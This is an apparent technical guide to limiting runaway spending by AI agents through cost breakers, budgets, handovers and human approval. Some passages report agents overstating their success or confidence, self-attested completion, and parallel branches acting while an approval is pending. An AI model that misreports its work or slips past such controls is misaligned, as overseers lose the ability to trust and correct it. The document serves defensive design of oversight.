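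The formula treats an unfinished task as worthless and requires someone to put a price on the result. Even a rough price can be useful. If the research tasks in the example are worth about $10 each, the legitimate runs that cost more than $50 were not worth finishing, and a limit that lets them finish is too high.

### Why most trips are false alarms

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are runaways, and that a breaker catches 95% of runaways and stops 2% of normal runs.

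| | Breaker trips | Breaker does not trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaways | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Normal runs | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

About 209 runs trip the breaker, and fewer than 5% of those are runaways, because the 2% error rate applies to 999 normal runs for every runaway.

Catching more runaways barely changes this. If the breaker caught all ten, they would still make up only 4.8% of the trips. Reducing false trips from 2% of normal runs to 0.2% would raise the share to 32%.

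The share also depends on how common runaways are. If 100 of the 10,000 runs were runaways, they would make up about 32% of trips with the same breaker. Cognizant's survey counted companies and the study by Hou and colleagues counted projects, so neither gives a rate per run. A company can estimate its own rate by having someone examine a sample of its trips and some expensive runs that didn't trip.

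Adding signals increases false alarms if any one of them can trip the breaker. Four independent signals that each stop 2% of normal runs would together stop nearly 8%. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 10%, together sent 47% of cases to review. Fully independent detectors would have sent 52%, so these overlapped only a little. The benchmark therefore uses a single threshold on the detectors' combined score.

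Requiring two signals at once has the opposite effect. If two independent signals each had the error rates in the example, the breaker would stop about nine runaways and only four normal runs. The gain would be smaller with real signals, which are not independent because a hard task is often both expensive and slow to show progress. The hard limit on total spend still has to stop a run without a second signal, or a run that appears to make progress could keep spending past the limit indefinitely.

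### From a warning to a halt

If every trip ended the run, the breaker in the example would end about 200 useful runs to stop nine or ten runaways. A milder first response does less damage when the alarm is false. Carbowitz and Kumar recommend warning at 80% of the budget, slowing the run at 90% and halting it at 100%. They list these steps as a precaution and report no test of them.

A warning helps only if someone has time to act on it. If a run spends $10 an hour, a person warned at $40 has an hour before spending reaches $50. At the pace of Mandiant's accounting agent, a run would spend that $10 in less than a second. Warning the agent may achieve little, since telling an agent about an enforced budget brought no measurable benefit in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues.

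Slowing a run, for instance by allowing fewer calls at once, gives a person more time to look at it. It may also help if the agent is retrying a service that is temporarily overloaded. But if nobody is watching and the fault is permanent, a slow loop eventually costs as much as a fast one.

Switching to a cheaper model reduces the cost of each step. Aran Khanna of Archera.ai, which helps companies cut cloud costs, told Mint that Anthropic's Sonnet can in some cases cost a twentieth as much as its stronger Opus. But Syphard warns that a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it has to repeat a task to get it right. Switching also doesn't stop a loop; at a twentieth of the price, the last $10 pays for twenty times as many repetitions.

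Pausing a run blocks further calls but keeps the run's state until someone decides what to do. A normal run that is paused loses time but not work, although it may miss a deadline. Every pause also adds to a reviewer's queue. Halting ends the run, so it suits clear cases such as a confirmed loop.

Microsoft argues that halting a legitimate run causes the outage that the breaker was meant to prevent. TokenOps tries to reduce a run's spending before halting it. When spending reaches about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and trims the prompt. It does this only once per run. If the next call might not fit in the remaining budget, it lowers the limit on the answer's length or halts the run. Once it halts a run, it refuses all later calls from that run until an operator resumes it.

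Microsoft's log of one run shows these steps in order. The test gave a research agent deliberately garbled search results, with text cut off and prices masked, and the agent kept searching. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the model and told the agent to answer from the information it already had. It then capped the length of the next answer. None of this kept the run from reaching the limit, where TokenOps halted it.

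Across 27 trials, average spending fell from $0.068 per run without TokenOps to $0.014 with it. The share of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. Part of that increase comes from the definition of success, because a run without TokenOps that finished its task over the cap did not count. Microsoft reports neither the quality of the answers nor how often a halt was a mistake. The runs also cost only a few cents each, so the results are weak evidence about runs that cost $50.

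TokenOps wraps the agent's calls to models and tools, so it still needs a gateway behind it to stop calls that bypass the wrapper.

### What a stopped run should leave behind

A hard stop can waste all the money spent on a run. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a task that needs more than one budget can never finish if each new run starts from the beginning with the same budget.

Their solution is to reserve part of the limit for a handover. If W is the limit and r the reserve, the agent works until it has used W − r, then has r left to write down what it did and what remains:

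(W − r) + r = W.

The reserve comes out of the limit. If it were added on top, the true limit would be W plus the cost of the summary, which nobody could know in advance from the settings. A handover that fails or hangs costs no more than the reserve and doesn't change the recorded outcome. An operator's emergency stop skips the handover, because the operator wants everything to end immediately.

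Bhardwaj and colleagues apply this to a time limit, but the same arithmetic works for a spending limit. With a $50 limit, a gateway could refuse ordinary calls at $49 and keep $1 for the handover. In the earlier example, a full-length call costs at most $0.80, so one summary would fit. If sixteen workers each had to write one, the reserve would need to be about $13. The gateway should allow each agent only one handover call, without tools, because a looping agent could otherwise spend the reserve continuing its loop.

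An agent that has just failed may not write an accurate account of its work. The surrounding software should therefore keep its own record of:

- the messages and tool results so far, and the version of each file the agents changed;
- the money spent, the reservations still open, and the counts of attempts and repairs;
- the sub-agents, with their tasks and finished results;
- every action outside the system, such as a payment or an email, and whether it succeeded;
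- anything still running, such as a rented server, which costs money even after model calls stop;
- the signal that tripped the breaker.

Half-finished actions are the most dangerous to mishandle. Suppose an agent has to issue 200 refunds, and the breaker stops it when it has completed 120 and requested the 121st but received no reply. Restarting from the beginning would pay the first 120 customers twice. Restarting from refund 121 might pay that customer twice, and restarting from refund 122 might leave that customer unpaid.

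To prevent this, the software saves each refund request with a unique reference before sending it, and saves the result afterwards. On restart, it looks for requests without a saved result and checks their status with the payment service. Many payment services also ignore a second request with the same reference, which makes a retry safe. Some actions, such as sending some emails, allow neither a status check nor a safe retry, so a person may have to find out whether they went through.

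File changes are easier to undo. Carbowitz and Kumar recommend saving a version of the code each time a group of parallel tasks finishes, so a developer can return to a version known to work. Their system doesn't roll back automatically.

The results also need to be labeled as partial. *Agentic Security* warns that a partial scan presented as complete is a false negative. If a breaker stops a security scan after 40 of 100 machines, a report of "no problems found" would wrongly clear the other 60.

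### Why a cost breaker should stay open

Waiting can give a failed server time to recover, but a looping agent will probably repeat itself when calls resume, because it still has the same instructions, record and broken tool.

A budget that renews on a schedule has the same effect as an automatic reset. With a $50 daily cap that renews each night, an eleven-day loop like the one in the GetOnStack story could still spend $550. That is far less than $47,000, but the cap never ends the loop, and a steady $50 a day may look like ordinary use.

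A daily budget can safely renew for new work, as long as any run that has tripped the breaker stays stopped. Each run also needs a total spending limit that never renews. A loop that spends $40 a day would never trip a $50 daily limit, but it would reach a $50 run limit on the second day.

Automatic reset is reasonable when something outside the run tripped the breaker. For example, a gateway may have refused calls because its database was down, or other people's work may have used up a shared daily budget. Those runs can continue once the database is back or the budget renews.

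Otherwise, someone should change something about the run before it resumes, for example by repairing a tool or clarifying an instruction. The person who resumes it could grant $5 first, and more only if the run makes measurable progress. This resembles the trial calls in a breaker's half-open state, and it limits the cost of a wrong decision to $5.

### Companies that cap their staff

Some companies cap what each employee may spend on AI. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* relays a Bloomberg report from November that Apple is imposing a hard cap of $200 a day on its engineers and may lower the allowance for other staff to $25. PMG, an American media agency, has a daily limit of $50, and Uber allows $1,500 a month for each coding tool. The table assumes that a month has 21 working days and that an employee's unattended agent also runs at weekends.

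| Company | Cap per employee | Most the employee can spend in a month | Most an eleven-day loop can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (engineers) | $200 a day | $4,200 | $2,200 |
| PMG | $50 a day | $1,050 | $550 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per tool | $1,500 per tool | $1,500 per tool |

A daily cap limits how much a malfunctioning agent can spend overnight, while a monthly cap limits the total cost of a loop that nobody notices. Uber's monthly cap of $1,500 would let an agent spend the full amount on the first night, but would then stop it until the next month.

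Supporters say caps make people think before using AI. John Campbell of the marketing agency Roast told Digiday that the agency's cap had stopped some staff from using AI for repetitive tasks better suited to ordinary software. Jonathan Whiteside of Dept, an agency that caps teams instead of individuals, says people become creative when they have to work within a limit. At PMG, staff who hit the cap more than once can get a larger budget or advice on using other models. Reaching the cap thus leads to a conversation between people, so a cap that interrupts legitimate work does less harm.

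Opponents worry that tight caps discourage experiments. Digiday adds that companies should experiment now, because investors' money is keeping prices low and AI will probably never be cheaper. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told IT Brew that competition is driving token prices down. These views of prices conflict, but either is a reason for looser caps today.

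Uneven use is a stronger objection to a uniform cap. According to Ramp figures reported in Mint, the 1% of Ramp's clients that spend the most on AI per employee pay about $7,450 per employee each month, compared with $11 for the median client. These figures compare companies, but if use within a company is similarly uneven, a uniform cap would stop only the heaviest users, who could be the most wasteful or the most productive.

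Some companies therefore use softer limits. At the agency Brainlabs, employees who reach their limit show their work to the head of their department, who raises the limit if the work is good. Domino Data Lab, a software company, bases each person's budget on the value it expects from their use of AI, and lets staff approve their own increases. This may suit a careful employee, but it is unsafe if an agent running under the employee's login can also approve increases. Ramp instead bars staff from using the most advanced models for some recurring overnight jobs, such as preparing a daily news briefing.

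None of these companies has published figures on the money its cap saved or the useful work it prevented, so the case for and against these caps rests mostly on executives' impressions. A personal cap doesn't separate spending on an employee's own work from spending by an agent left running. A company with both kinds of spending needs a separate limit on each run, based on the cost of similar runs.

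## Where the human decision is placed

A person can make a decision about an agent's work before a risky action, after a breaker trips, when a run needs more money, or after the run ends. Fewer than half of the companies in Cognizant's survey had defined such a decision point for most of their workflows.

Suppose a company processes 200 refund claims in a run with a $50 limit. An orchestrator directs three workers. A checker compares the claims with order records, a payer issues the refunds, and a writer emails the customers.

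| Placement | What the person can still prevent | What waits | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a risky action | That action | The branch that asked, and sometimes the rest of the run | Time on every such action, including harmless ones |
| Adjudication after a trip | Further spending, and actions not yet taken | The whole run, or the branch that tripped | A late result, plus charges for anything still running, such as a rented server |
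| Approval of more budget | Spending above the current limit | Nothing until the budget runs out | Nothing if the answer comes in time, otherwise a trip |
| Review after the run | The same fault in later runs | Nothing | More faulty runs before anyone notices |

### What each placement can prevent

Having a person approve each action gives close control over harm but little over cost. If the payer has to ask before each refund, a person can stop a wrong payment. But a checker that repeats a database query all night never takes an action that needs approval. Approving 200 refunds at a minute each would also take someone three hours and twenty minutes.

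*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military agents, offers a middle course. Each action has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must pause when its scores add up to a budget set by the operational commander. Only a person can authorise more. If a refund scored 0.1 and the budget was 2, the payer would have to ask for approval after every 20 refunds. The rule checks the total after each action, so an action that scores 1 could take the total from 1.9 to 2.9. Including the next action's score in the check before it runs would prevent this, just as reserving money before a payment prevents overspending. The proposal also keeps the count in the agent's own tool module, so it has the same weaknesses as any other limit inside the agent.

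A request for more budget causes no delay if it comes early enough. If a run spends r dollars an hour and a reviewer takes t hours to answer, the software should ask when the remaining budget falls to r·t. For example, a run with a $50 budget that spends $4 an hour and waits two hours for an answer should ask once it has spent $42. If it asked at $49, the work would stop for an hour and three quarters. A loop as fast as the one Mandiant described leaves no time for a reviewer to answer, so the breaker still has to stop the run without waiting.

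Human review after an action suits work that is cheap and reversible. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint that tests how agent frameworks pause and stop, notes that CrewAI's human-input feature asks for feedback only after a tool has run. If the tool issues refunds, the money has already been sent when the reviewer is asked.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives three grounds for escalation: low confidence, an irreversible action, and a run that exceeds its budget. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has nearly the same list, but its third condition is a loop or too many reasoning steps.

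A person should approve irreversible actions in advance and decide what happens when a run reaches its budget limit. Software outside the agent can detect both cases by checking the tool against a list and the spending against the budget. Low confidence is harder to use as a trigger because the estimate comes from the model, and an agent stuck in a loop may be confident at every step. *A2H* does not set a confidence threshold, while *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives one from the costs of a mistake and of a person's time.

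### From the trip to the ruling

Suppose the checker gets stuck on claim 131, whose order number contains a character that the database rejects. It sends nearly the same query again and again until the run reaches its limit.

The company has to decide in advance how much of the agent tree to freeze when the breaker trips. When the run's total reaches the limit, everything stops. When one worker uses up its own share, the gateway can freeze that worker and every agent it started, and let the others finish any work that doesn't depend on the frozen agents. For example, the writer could still email the customers whose refunds have gone through. But if nobody knows the cause yet, freezing the whole run is safer, since the other workers may be using the same broken tool.

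The freeze also has to cover actions that don't require a paid call. A cost breaker refuses paid calls, but a payer with nine refunds in its queue may be able to send them without calling the model again. In *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, an agent's program checks between actions whether someone has paused or stopped the agent, so a pause doesn't interrupt an action halfway. A stop also overrides any approval the agent is waiting for, so a late approval can't trigger an action after the run has stopped.

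The software then assembles a case file for the reviewer.

| What the reviewer needs | In the refund run | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Process 200 refund claims for customer service | The job scheduler |
| Spending against forecast | $49.40 spent; 95% of similar runs cost less than $35 | The gateway and records of past runs |
| Last useful result | Claim 130, when spending stood at $13 | Saved results |
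| Repeated steps | About 400 nearly identical queries | The log of tool calls |
| Pending side effects | 120 refunds paid, one requested without a reply, nine approved but not sent | The payment service and saved requests |
| Cost to finish | About $7, if someone repairs the query | The cost of the first 130 claims |

The 130 finished claims cost $13, or $0.10 each, so the other 70 should cost about $7 once the query is repaired. No amount would be enough to finish them without the repair. Dividing all the spending by 130 gives a misleading $0.38 per claim, or about $27 for the other 70, because it includes the $36.40 spent on claim 131.

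TokenOps collects part of such a file. Microsoft records the step and the policy that halted a run, and breaks down spending by agent and call.

The agent's own summary can explain what it was trying to do, but it shouldn't be the only evidence. The checker could truthfully report that it has finished 65% of the claims and needs a little more money. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the fault here self-attestation. Even a strict check proves little if the agent being judged supplies the value being tested. Their harness stores an agent's claim to have finished but never uses it to decide whether the work is done. In one test, they pair a worker that always claims success with a check that always refuses, and the run must halt.

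*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a design for scientific agents in which each question to a person has an identifier, a set of choices, a recommendation and the facts behind that recommendation. Separating the facts from the recommendation lets a reviewer disagree with one without doubting the other. The software rejects an answer that doesn't match its question, so a reply to an earlier request can't resume a later run.

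The case should go to someone who can judge the task and authorise the spending, or to two people if no one person can do both. In the refund run, a customer-service manager knows whether late refunds matter, and a developer can repair the query. The company's settings should determine who reviews the case, because an agent that could choose its reviewer could choose whoever approves most readily.

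Suppose the manager approves another $10 after the developer has made the repair and asked the payment service about the missing reply. The software records who decided, on what evidence, how much they granted and what had to change. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep a log in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone later edits an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The last entry, which contains the final verdict, has no later entry to check it against. Keeping a copy of the last entry's fingerprint where the run can't reach it makes changes to that entry detectable too.

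The ruling takes effect when the gateway raises the run's limit from $50 to $60. If the agent were only told that it may continue, the gateway would still refuse its calls. Approved calls should still be checked. In *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, an approval only updates the system's records, and the software then checks the action against the rules again. If other agents have spent the money in the meantime, the call fails.

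### Who may raise the limit

An agent shouldn't be able to raise its own limit, because the limit would then be only advice. Agents are also poor judges of whether more money will help, as Lin and colleagues found.

The operator who started the run understands the task better than a second person would, but has already spent $50 without a result and so has a reason to keep going. The agent may also share the operator's login, which would let it approve its own requests. The approval should therefore come from a second person, through a login that the agent can't use.

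*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that a human authority must explicitly approve and document any increase in agents' autonomy. A larger budget increases autonomy because it lets the agents act for longer before anyone checks them.

For a few dollars, the delay from adding a second approver may do more harm than the spending. A company could let the operator add $5 once per run, let the team's budget holder add up to $50, and require two approvers above that. These amounts should apply to the run's total increase, or someone could avoid the $50 rule by making ten requests for $5. Each increase should also apply only to the run it was approved for. If the reviewer raises the default limit instead, every later run gets the extra money without anyone reviewing it.

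### AgentCity's panel of adjudicators

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system of government for agents that work together but have different owners. The agents vote on tasks, budgets and deadlines and write them into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. People set the rules for judging the agents, including the thresholds for freezing their work, and no agent can change those rules.

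Software uses two independent scorers to compare each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, and freezes the work if it finds an anomaly. Cost does not trigger the freeze, although a spending limit could lead to the same procedure. A panel of at least five people then examines the record and can lift the freeze, order sanctions or amend the rules. Nobody connected with a participating agent may judge the case, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. Removing a member takes a two-thirds majority.

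The software halts suspect work without waiting for the panel of adjudicators. Even if the panel fails to act, agents that perform badly lose future tasks as their reputation scores fall.

AgentCity is a design proposal. Ruan and Zhang describe a planned experiment with 200 agents, for which they had not yet chosen the main language model. They intend to simulate the human adjudicators, so even a good result would not show how real panels behave. The panel would also be too expensive for small runs. At $60 an hour, ten minutes from each of five members costs $50, as much as the whole refund run. Letting people set thresholds while agents divide a budget is cheaper to copy and needs no blockchain.

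### When nobody answers

If no one answers, the limit should stay where it is. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise advises that software running cybersecurity agents should fail closed if a review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. For the refund run, the software could reasonably notify a deputy after four hours and end the run after a day. Ending it means spending the handover reserve, shutting down rented servers and keeping the record of unfinished refunds.

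Waiting can cost money even when every agent is idle. The caching discount may lapse during a long pause, so the next call may cost full price. For an input of 200,000 tokens, that is $0.60 instead of about $0.06.

The proof by Bhardwaj and colleagues that every run ends also does not cover unanswered approval requests. In their harness, a pending approval suspends the whole graph of agents, and the theorem explicitly excludes this state. The proof is based on counting attempts, and a suspended run makes none, so no limit on attempts can end the wait.

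A deadline can, if software outside the agents treats silence as refusal. With at most Q requests and a deadline of D hours for each, waiting adds no more than Q·D hours to the run. Money needs a similar limit. If the original budget is B and each approval adds at most g, the run can spend up to

B + Q·g.

With three requests, a 24-hour deadline for each and $10 per approval, the refund run could wait up to three days and spend up to $80. Without a maximum number of requests, a reviewer who always agreed could keep a loop running indefinitely, and spending would continue past the original $50 limit.

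### How frameworks document pausing and resuming

Agent frameworks let agents pause mainly so that a person can approve an action, and their documentation describes different ways to resume. The table compares LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, OpenAI's for its Agents SDK, and AG-UI's *Interrupts*, which describes a protocol that connects agents to the apps people use.

| | While a person decides | After the answer |
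|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Saves the state and waits indefinitely | Restarts the paused step from its beginning |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Returns the pending approvals and a state that developers can store | Continues the same run from that state |
| AG-UI | Ends the run with an interrupt as its outcome | Starts a new run that carries the answers |

When LangGraph restarts a step after a person answers a question, any model call made before the question runs again, which can add to the cost. LangChain warns against asking repeatedly inside one step, because the first answer replays one round, the second replays two, and so on. Five answers would replay 15 rounds in total, adding $12 if each round began with a call costing $0.80. LangChain recommends one question per step, with side effects placed after the pause. It also advises checking prices, stock and similar facts again after a long wait.

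AG-UI's method requires care with identifiers because a single task interrupted by a question may count as two runs. If the gateway gave each run its own budget, every answer from a person would restore the full $50, even if the answer had nothing to do with money.

OpenAI supports long waits by letting developers store a paused run. *Human in the loop*, OpenAI's guide to the Python edition of the SDK, recommends saving a version marker with the stored run in case the prompts or tools change before a person responds. But a pause does not guarantee that a person decides. The sample code in *Guardrails and human review* prints the name of each pending action and then approves it automatically. This keeps the example short, but if a developer copied it unchanged, no person would review the actions.

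OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automatic review feature. OpenAI notes that applications built with the SDK don't inherit it, so their developers have to add the review and its enforcement themselves.

When approval happens in a separate system, LangChain recommends treating the message that resumes the agent only as a sign that the operator has returned. The agent's program should then query the approval system for the actual decision. This fits an external breaker well, because typing "approved" into the agent's window doesn't change the limit at the gateway.

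### Branches that carry on during a pause

Khan found in a preprint that an approval request often doesn't pause the rest of the run. The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK all let an action in a parallel branch go ahead while another branch was waiting for approval, and rejecting the request afterwards couldn't undo the action.

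Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions still run during an approval pause. All 577 parallel actions in the same step as the approval request ran. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the workflow. A quicker reviewer wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework lets anyone answer.

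In tests with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs had this fault. It may be less common in ordinary work, since in episodes from τ-bench, an independent benchmark, models made their changes one at a time.

The same gap can let spending continue. If one of sixteen parallel workers in a step pauses for approval and the other fifteen each complete fifty turns, at the first section's cost of $8.10 per fifty turns, those fifteen spend $121.50 while the reviewer considers the request.

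Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that holds every side effect until someone decides whether to allow it. In Khan's own tests, it blocked every fault measured in the preprint, as long as all actions passed through it. A spending gateway also depends on all actions passing through it.

Other branches, even when they are meant to continue, can spend the money that the frozen branch needs. If the payer and the writer keep working while the checker waits, the reviewer may approve a $7 repair and find that only $2 remains. When the gateway freezes a branch, it should reserve the estimated cost of finishing it, and release that money if the reviewer decides to stop the branch.

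### Duplicate and circular requests

When a shared budget runs out, the gateway refuses every agent that tries to make a call, and each may ask for help. If sixteen workers each requested $5, a reviewer who approved the requests one by one would grant $80 for a single shortage. The gateway should open one case each time the breaker trips, attach later refusals to that case and apply the reviewer's decision once.

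OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the JavaScript edition of the SDK, explains that starting a sub-agent and using a tool inside it can each require approval. These are separate requests, even though they look like duplicates. Both appear on the outermost run, so a person could approve starting the payer and still reject one of its refunds. *Research-Native by Construction* describes answering the most deeply nested pause first, and leaving that level paused if the software doesn't accept the answer.

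Agents can also escalate a case to each other without it reaching a person. The blog post *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (tianpan.co) gives the example of a customer who was charged for support that never arrived and wants access restored. The support agent classifies the case as a billing problem and passes it to the billing agent, which classifies it as a support problem and passes it back. Each team's dashboard records a successful transfer.

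The post recommends keeping a log of hand-offs outside the agents, and a rule that a case can't return to an agent it has just left unless a supervisor accepts the reason. An agent that disagrees with a transfer should reject it and explain why, to make the disagreement visible. The post also suggests a cap of three or five hand-offs per conversation, which would trip long before most spending limits. It doesn't test these measures, and its opening example is the unverified $47,000 story.

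Loops of this kind can be hard to find in records of past runs. The post cites a study of cycle detection in 1,575 runs of a stock-market application. A method based only on the structure of the calls had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cycles and false alarms, of 0.08 out of 1. A method based on redundant messages scored 0.28, and a combination of the two scored 0.72.

An agent acting as supervisor doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can send the case back down. A stricter rule allows an unresolved request to move only up the tree. A request from an agent two levels below the orchestrator would then reach a person in three steps. For spending limits, the gateway can open the case as soon as the breaker trips, so no agent has to pass it on.

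## When a decision is worth a person's time

Sending every tripped run to a reviewer can cost more than it saves. If ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $5, asking about a decision with only $2 at stake loses money whatever the answer is. Whether to ask depends on the cost of a review, the cost of a mistake and the chance of one.

### The basic threshold

Suppose an agent is about to issue a refund. A review costs c_l, a wrong refund costs c_w, and the agent has a chance p of being right. Acting without a review costs (1 − p)·c_w on average. Asking is cheaper when

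(1 − p)·c_w > c_l, or p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, a review is worth it when the agent's probability of being right, p, is below 95%. At p = 90%, acting without review costs $10 on average, so a review saves $5. At p = 98%, acting without review costs $2 on average, so a review wastes $3. If a mistake costs only $20, the threshold falls to 75%.

The rule assumes that the company knows both costs and that a correct action costs nothing. It also assumes that the reviewer is always right and that p is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the actions with an estimated 90% chance of being right are right.

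Reviewers make mistakes too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the more general rule, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the reviewer is right with probability r, the threshold becomes r − c_l/c_w. A 95% threshold falls to 92% if the reviewer is right 97% of the time, and to 85% if the reviewer is right 90% of the time.

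*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model, and adds a term for the work this saves the agent. If finishing would have cost the agent another $2, the threshold rises from 92% to 94%. A reviewer who only approves or rejects an action doesn't save that money.

### How models behave when they can escalate

*Act or Escalate?*, an April 2026 preprint from Harvard Business School and Johns Hopkins, derives the basic threshold and tests how closely language models follow it. In four main tasks, which used records of real human decisions, eight models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash,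 was a side check. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families.

In each trial, the model made a prediction, with a hint about how accurate such predictions are. One hint was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then either acted on its prediction or passed the decision to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hints to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

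| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

These figures come from straight lines fitted to the results. A figure above 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate more than half of cases even when the model's prediction is certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. The prompts in these trials didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt could find that its agent went from asking about most decisions to seldom asking.

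To measure calibration, the researchers removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They then found the hinted accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often, and treated this as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

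An accurate average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method is also indirect, and some models' escalation rates both rose and fell as accuracy increased, so the same rate could correspond to several accuracies.

The researchers then tried to get two models to follow a rule that treats a mistake as four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. The table shows how often the models followed it.

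| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen but improved GPT-5-mini by 11.1 points, despite the claim in the preprint's introduction that stating them has no effect on its own. Both models did best when they had the costs and more room to reason.

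Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and compared the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. With the original wording, the trained model followed the rule in every test, including those on films, which were not in its training. Without the hint, it followed the rule only about 84% of the time on the two tasks tested, and 48–68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as asking. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly, so it still needed to be given a reliable probability.

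The preprint also proves that the expected cost rises with the size of any systematic error in the probability. With the $5 review and the $100 mistake, an agent that overestimates its chances by ten points asks only when its true chance is below 85%. It would issue a refund with an 88% chance of being right, at an expected cost of $12, instead of asking for a $5 review. An agent that underestimates its chances by ten points asks about everything, which wastes at most $5 per decision.

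If true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, overconfidence of ten percentage points would add 50 cents to the average cost of a decision, and underconfidence of ten points would add about 12 cents. Overconfidence of twenty points would add $2. Shaikh proves a related bound and concludes that improving the estimate helps more than improving the rule that uses it.

### Letting agents decide when to ask

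Agents' own confidence estimates are too unreliable to be the only trigger for escalation. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 software tasks, then an agent built on the same model inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
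| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Falling confidence during a run was not a useful warning either. Confidence estimates fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, and they fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. A trigger based on falling confidence would have interrupted successful runs about as often as failed ones.

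A company can correct estimates that are too high on average by comparing them with past results. For GPT, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the correction doesn't help distinguish good runs from bad ones. In random pairs of one successful run and one failed run, GPT's estimate was higher for the successful run only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction, most runs would have an estimate near 35%, so the threshold rule would send nearly all of them to a person or nearly none.

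Asking the inspecting agent to look for bugs raised the figure for Claude from 55% to 64%, although with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. It also raised the average cost of an inspection across the models from $0.23 to $0.52. Results are a little better for simpler work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), all the models overestimated their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

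Agents also often fail to ask when they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) added three to five gaps or contradictions to each of 300 database and software tasks. The agents could use a tool to ask a simulated person questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and its questions resolved only 14% of the gaps. On the software tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask.

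Every task in the benchmark required resolving every gap, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work. Training that rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones led it to ask better questions and solve more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

An agent should be free to ask for help, but the company shouldn't assume the work is going well just because the agent hasn't asked. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The software rejected malformed requests but accepted poor business decisions, so those decisions produced no error for the agent to correct.

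### Stop, continue or ask

When a run reaches its spending limit, the company can stop it, let it continue or ask a reviewer. Let q be the chance that the run succeeds with more money, v the value of the finished result, and b the extra spending. The money already spent can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth qv − b. A perfect reviewer would approve only the runs that would succeed, which is worth q(v − b). Compared with continuing, the review adds (1 − q)·b by avoiding spending on runs that would fail. Compared with stopping, it adds q(v − b) by saving runs that would succeed. The review's value is the smaller of these two amounts, since the company could, without asking, have chosen the better of stopping and continuing.

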